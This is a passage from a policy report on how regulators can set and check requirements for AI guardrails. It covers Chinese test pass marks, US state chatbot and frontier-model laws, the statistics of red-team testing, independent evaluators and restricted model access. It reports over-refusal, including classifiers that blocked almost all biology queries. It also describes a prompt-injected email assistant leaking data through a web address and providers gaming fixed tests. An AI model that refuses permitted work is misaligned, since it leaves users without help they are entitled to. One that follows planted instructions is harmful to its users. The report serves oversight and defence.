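| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model output, checked by people | Answers to 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model output, checked by software | Answers to 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
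| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filter changes it, so a provider can't use a good filter to hide weak safety training. This avoids the confusion that *0%, 45%, or 99%* found in published results. Because the test questions are meant to provoke risky output, and the provider must separately screen what users type, the 90% mark doesn't mean that users see a forbidden answer one time in ten.

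The questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, which the provider must update at least once a month. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20. The pass mark applies to the average over all the risks, so with a bank of exactly 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on each of three risks, pass everything else and still score about 92.5%. Chance also affects the result, because a model that would pass 89% of such questions in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000.

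The limit on refusals is more unusual. Neither the European ban nor the code of practice sets a comparable limit. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. The test questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, along with gender and health. A provider therefore can't pass by training its model to avoid these subjects, although the answers must still respect the political restrictions.

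The tests cover some failures much better than others. They check each answer separately for discriminatory content, so they would probably miss a model that politely rated one of two identical job applicants lower. They also use a prepared set of questions, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep changing the wording. However, the standard requires providers to monitor for injection and other attacks, and to repeat their safety assessment after every important model update.

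The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, so providers have no direct legal duty to follow it. The appendix with the tests is also only "for reference". But according to its introduction, the standard supports the registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. Chinese regulations require such services to pass a safety assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A provider that ignored the standard would probably need to convince officials in some other way that its service was safe.

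Companies with products to register, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, and their involvement may have limited it to requirements they could meet. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

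### State laws in the United States

In the United States, some of the most specific duties come from the states. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it on its website. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

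New York's law took effect two months earlier. It requires reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Neither law sets a detection rate. From July 2027, Californian operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports will give outsiders data they now lack, but they won't show how many people in distress the chatbot missed or whether anyone followed the referral. Zuromski and colleagues object to treating a referral as proof of a good response, and their objection applies to this count too.

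California's frontier model law, SB 53, applies to the most computationally demanding models and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

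These laws let the state hold a company to its own promises. In California, a company that falls short of its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A modest framework may therefore be easier to comply with than an ambitious one, even if the company's guardrails are weaker.

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. In such lawsuits, courts can examine how a chatbot treated particular users, which a published protocol can't show. But the lawsuits usually come after the alleged harm, and the states have to prove their case.

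## What regulators can reasonably require

A regulator can enforce a commitment or a numerical target only if someone can check whether the company has met it. For each proposed requirement, a regulator should ask whether companies can meet it, whether an outsider can check that they have, and whether they could meet it without making anyone safer.

### Bans and fixed tests

The strictest requirement is that a system must never produce a certain output. Software can comply fully if the rule names an exact phrase or action, but Amer and colleagues conclude that no filter can exactly enforce a rule that describes the output by its meaning or effect. Every large chatbot would sometimes break such a rule, and the regulator would have to decide which companies to punish. A company could reduce its violations by refusing everything related to the subject, but Amer and colleagues warn that this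 can also be dangerous. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that a defender needs to recognise a weakness.

However, a total ban has moral force, because few people would accept a law that set a tolerable number of child abuse images. Lawmakers can limit the ban to systems built to make such material and require adequate safeguards from providers of other systems, as the European Union has done.

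A pass mark on a fixed set of questions is much easier to meet, and a regulator can easily check the result by rerunning the test. But a company can train its model on the questions, and the result is weak evidence of how the model handles questions that aren't on the list. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from YouTube. Searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so an auditor who tried only the usual terms would have missed the problem.

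A company can also retake the test until it passes. A model with a one-in-six chance of passing has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh questions. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the questions, keeping them secret and counting every attempt.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a guardrail fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

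(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence. It is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The limit applies only to the kinds of cases the tester sampled. It doesn't cover Arabic requests if the test used only English ones, or new jailbreaks if it used only known ones. The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 basic attacks 100 times each, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 trials, and a clean result supports a failure rate only below about 10%. A judge that misses successful attacks also raises the limit. The one used by Timm and colleagues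 missed 23.6% of them, which would raise a limit of 0.1% to about 0.13%.

A test that is too small can also fail good products. Suppose the law allows a filter to block one in 1,000 harmless requests, and a filter blocks only one in 2,000. If the regulator requires it to block none of 3,000 harmless requests, it will fail about 78% of the time. If the test instead used 30,000 harmless requests and allowed up to 20 wrong blocks, the filter would pass about 92% of the time. A filter that blocked exactly one in 1,000 would pass only about 4% of the time.

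For scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction. A score of 90% on 1,000 samples is therefore uncertain by about two percentage points. Reducing the margin to half a point takes about 14,000 samples. A regulator who wants to be 95% confident that a model's true score is at least 90% should set the pass mark for 1,000 samples at about 92%.

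### An error rate against a stated attacker

Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy specify which errors are acceptable, how often they may occur, and for which uses and attackers. It should also specify who reviews the cases the guardrail gets wrong.

A rule for ordinary use can be fairly simple. For example, it might limit a service to blocking one in 1,000 of the requests its policy allows, measured on a random sample of the previous month's traffic. An auditor with access to the traffic can check this, although people have to decide which of the blocked requests the policy allowed.

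A rule can specify the resources that testers have when they attack a service, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers. For example, it could require five experienced testers with 40 hours each, automated tools and all published research on the safeguard. The service passes if the testers find no method that works on most of the forbidden questions. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they withstood testers with specified tools.

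The AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break one system's biology safeguards, so the best providers can probably meet such a rule in the subjects they defend most heavily, but many other providers would fail it.

Checking the rule takes skilled people and access to the complete system, including any older model that handles flagged requests. A provider that chooses its own testers can choose weak ones. It can also pass by refusing nearly everything, so the rule needs a separate limit on over-refusal. Any rating should expire after a fixed period, because attackers' tools improve, and whenever the provider changes the model or the filter.

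### A duty to manage risk

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue against relying mainly on fixed rules. They use "guardrail" for a legal rule that prescribes a design or a result, and "leash" for a legal duty to monitor a system. A company with such a duty identifies the risks of its product, plans how to reduce them, tests whether the plan works and corrects it. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the records.

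Their main reason is that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to write the right rules in advance. Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do. A fixed rule can fail even when its purpose is clear. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from using postcode as a proxy for race, and might stop its developer from checking for racial bias.

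Requiring companies to plan has worked in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and that foodborne illness fell after regulators required food companies to plan for safety. They also suggest that an outside review might have prevented a death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car hit a woman crossing a road at night. A reviewer might have asked the company for more night-time tests.

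Companies can meet a duty to manage risk, but an inspector can check a company's plan more easily than whether it works. A company with weak guardrails can still write an impressive plan. In the food and pollution studies, researchers could compare plans with cases of illness and measured emissions. Few comparable data exist for guardrails, so a regulator might not discover for years that a plan had failed.

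Coglianese and Crum accept that success is never guaranteed. They would impose stricter duties on companies with poor records and, in some cases, require the regulator to approve the plan. They also accept fixed rules for specific, well-understood risks, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. A regulator can therefore combine the two approaches by setting numerical limits for failures that people know how to measure and requiring companies to look for the rest.

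### Disclosure, incident reports and liability

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues judge proposed rules by their technical and institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if engineers have an agreed way to comply with it, and institutionally feasible if a government body has the staff and powers to enforce it. A rule requiring companies to disclose a filter's false positive rate is not technically feasible until they agree on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic, for example, excludes harmless requests that it deliberately blocks as a safety margin.

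Some proposals would give governments information about new risks, for example by requiring companies to report harmful incidents. Companies can meet a reporting duty cheaply, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company has left out. A company that monitors its service less will find less to report. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents after examining a million conversations, and another reports five after examining 10,000. The second company's rate is more than 12 times as high, though its lower total makes it look safer. The law should therefore specify what companies must monitor and require them to report how many conversations they examined.

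Reports from other people can fill some of the gaps. Coglianese and Crum point to the American aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots. A similar system for chatbots could take reports from users and the company's employees.

Liability lets a company choose its own guardrails and makes it pay if they fail. It works best when the victim knows about the harm, can prove what caused it and can sue a company able to pay. A family could meet these conditions if a chatbot encouraged their son to hurt himself. A rejected job applicant rarely can, because she may never learn that a model treated her differently. The damages from a biological attack could exceed everything the company owns.

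Companies can also use contracts to pass the cost to someone with less control over the failure, as the cloud platforms' standard terms do. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that rules work better when lawmakers aim them at whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. If a model update disrupts a bank's filter, the provider is probably best placed, because it knew the update was coming. If the bank gave its chatbot unnecessary access to customers' addresses, the bank is best placed.

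### Who has to prove safety

El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to presume that large AI models break the law until their developers show otherwise. Each model would need a certificate from a well-funded, independent agency before anyone could sell it. They compare this with the rules for aircraft, medicines, food and cars. Their strongest argument concerns access to evidence, because developers hold the data and outsiders who suspect a violation often can't prove it.

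Their mathematical argument is about models that memorise private information from training data, and attackers who plant material in that data. Most filters address a different problem, and the argument doesn't establish how often a filter for weapons advice will fail.

A presumption of guilt also needs a standard that a company could meet. No general-purpose chatbot could meet a standard of never producing a forbidden output, but if the standard were a stated error rate against a stated attacker, a developer could supply the proof and the agency could repeat the tests. This burden would be easier to justify for systems that could contribute to mass deaths than for a chatbot that recommends films.

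Guha and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that strict rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and that a rule may regulate the wrong thing. When they wrote, no American agency was well placed to audit AI systems. They recommend against creating a single new agency for all of AI, and suggest that government oversee private auditors instead.

Supporters of strict rules can answer that feasibility depends partly on what the law demands. In 1970 the United States ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90%, although they had no proven way to do it. The government postponed the deadlines, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Something similar happened on a small scale in June 2026, when export controls on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to train a new classifier in less than three weeks.

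However, that classifier was a response to one technique, and it raised more false alarms. Guardrails also face attackers who look for ways around them. Catalytic converters don't have that problem, and an instrument can measure how much pollution gets through them. A strict rule is therefore most likely to improve guardrails when regulators can measure the improvement, taking into account the harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

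### Who may evaluate a model

Many of these requirements depend on evaluators whom the public can trust. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The same month, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Illinois lawmakers had passed a bill requiring independent audits. The proposals differ on who may conduct the tests or audits.

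In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

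Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, would require licences. Hashim cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The rule on payment doesn't remove this pressure, because a company that dislikes a result can hire another evaluator next time.

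The draft would also limit what the government could do with a bad result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators.

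*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He also promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators.

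Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He adds that an evaluator the company chose may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

The export controls on Fable 5 help explain both positions. The government acted quickly, but LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the result as in effect a licensing system. It argues that, whether or not the decision was wise, Congress urgently needs to pass a law for such cases. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was considering another solution, an independent AI regulator modelled on the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

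A regulator could ease the conflict of interest by charging companies a fee and assigning the evaluators itself, so that companies couldn't choose who tested them. It could also repeat a small share of the tests to catch careless evaluators. It would need some expert staff to do either.

### Limiting access

When a guardrail isn't good enough, a company or a government can limit who uses the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the model had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and browser. The restriction was a temporary substitute for classifiers. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with classifiers around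 it.

A company can easily comply with a limit on access, and a regulator can check compliance using customer lists and login records. The limit also doesn't depend on a filter recognising a dangerous request. It can still fail if an approved organisation has a dishonest employee or someone steals one of its passwords.

Restricted release has drawbacks that a filter's error rate doesn't measure. A large bank approved for access can repair its software before attackers have a similar model, while a small hospital without access has to wait. A regulator could require the company to publish its criteria for choosing who gets access and to give rejected organisations a way to appeal. The restriction also gives defenders limited time, since open models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

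Restrictions on public access do not cover use inside the company. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its employees would still use the model, and agents built on it could act on the company's computers. A duty to evaluate a model should therefore begin before the company uses it widely, even if the company never intends to sell it.

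### Weapons advice

Amer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a system or a restriction to say what exactly the proposal assures, what harm the restriction itself might cause, and who can question the system and repair it. The answers differ greatly from one use to another.

For advice on biological weapons, a regulator can reasonably require a model to meet a minimum standard of resistance to a specified type of attacker, tested by people the provider did not choose. An average failure rate across ordinary users would be nearly useless, because almost none of them want to build a weapon. A clean result on 3,000 realistic attacks would help, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because the true failure rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a service that faced 100 hostile requests a day would allow about one success every ten days. The provider should therefore monitor for repeated attempts,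 report successful attacks and restrict access if the model fails the test.

The restriction harms people with legitimate questions, as it did when Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The rule should limit how often the system refuses ordinary questions from students and doctors. It should also give toxicologists and vaccine researchers a way to apply for wider access, and require the provider to name a person who can correct the filter.

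Guha and colleagues ask whether the model is the right thing to regulate. They discuss a 2023 exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Among other things, the chatbots named companies unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers may be more effective. Today's models are far more capable, so the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. But screening DNA orders would still protect the public from someone using a downloaded model, which no provider's filter can do.

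### An assistant with access to email

A regulator can require exact limits on what an email assistant does. For example, the assistant could be required to send messages only to people the user has approved, and its access could be required to end as soon as the user withdraws it. Software outside the model can enforce both rules even when the model follows a planted instruction.

An inspector can check the software and then try to send a message to an unapproved address through every tool the assistant has. One success shows a violation, so the inspector doesn't need thousands of samples to estimate a rate. The inspector does need to know every route by which the assistant can send data, because a hidden one, such as a web address that contains part of an email, would make the assurance false.

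A company could technically satisfy the rule by asking the user to approve every contact when she installs the assistant. Regulators should therefore require narrow permissions by default and a separate approval for each new recipient. Amer and colleagues warn that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight. Amina, whose assistant sends meeting times to Ben, needs to see the actual address and message and have enough time to refuse. If the assistant asks her 50 times a day, she will probably stop reading the requests.

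These limits make the assistant less convenient, because it can't answer a new client without Amina's help. They also don't stop every attack: a stranger's email could still make the assistant give Ben the wrong time or hide a message about a deadline. For these remaining attacks, the regulator can ask only for a measured success rate against stated attackers, a log that Amina can search and a simple way to undo changes.

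### Screening job applications

Banning particular words or any mention of race would be almost useless for a model that screens job applications. The regulator first has to choose a measure of fairness. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them incompatible. If the choice were left to employers, each could pick the measure that made its own system look best.

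As a practical minimum, regulators could require employers to run a test with pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or sex. If the two applicants got different answers in about 6% of pairs, as they did from GPT-3.5-turbo, about 2,200 pairs would be enough to measure the average gap to within one percentage point. Software can create these pairs in an afternoon, while a small employer may wait years for enough real applicants. The employer should also report how many individual decisions changed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

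The employer could game the test by running it with a short, neutral prompt and then adding its company description and selection rules in real use. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps when they added such details. The law should therefore require employers to test the exact model, prompt and job descriptions they use, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. An auditor can check this by comparing the test records with the system's logs.

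Even a good result shows only that the chosen signs made little difference on average. Real applications contain other clues, so the employer should also audit its actual decisions if it has enough applicants and the legal right to use the data. Rejected applicants need to know that a model took part, and need access to a reviewer with the time and authority to change the decision.

Banning automated screening altogether would also have a drawback. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that employers might return to human decision-makers, who have their own biases. In an earlier experiment, human recruiters at large American companies favoured White names, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A regulator deciding whether to allow such a model should ask for the same paired test of the hiring process that the model would replace.
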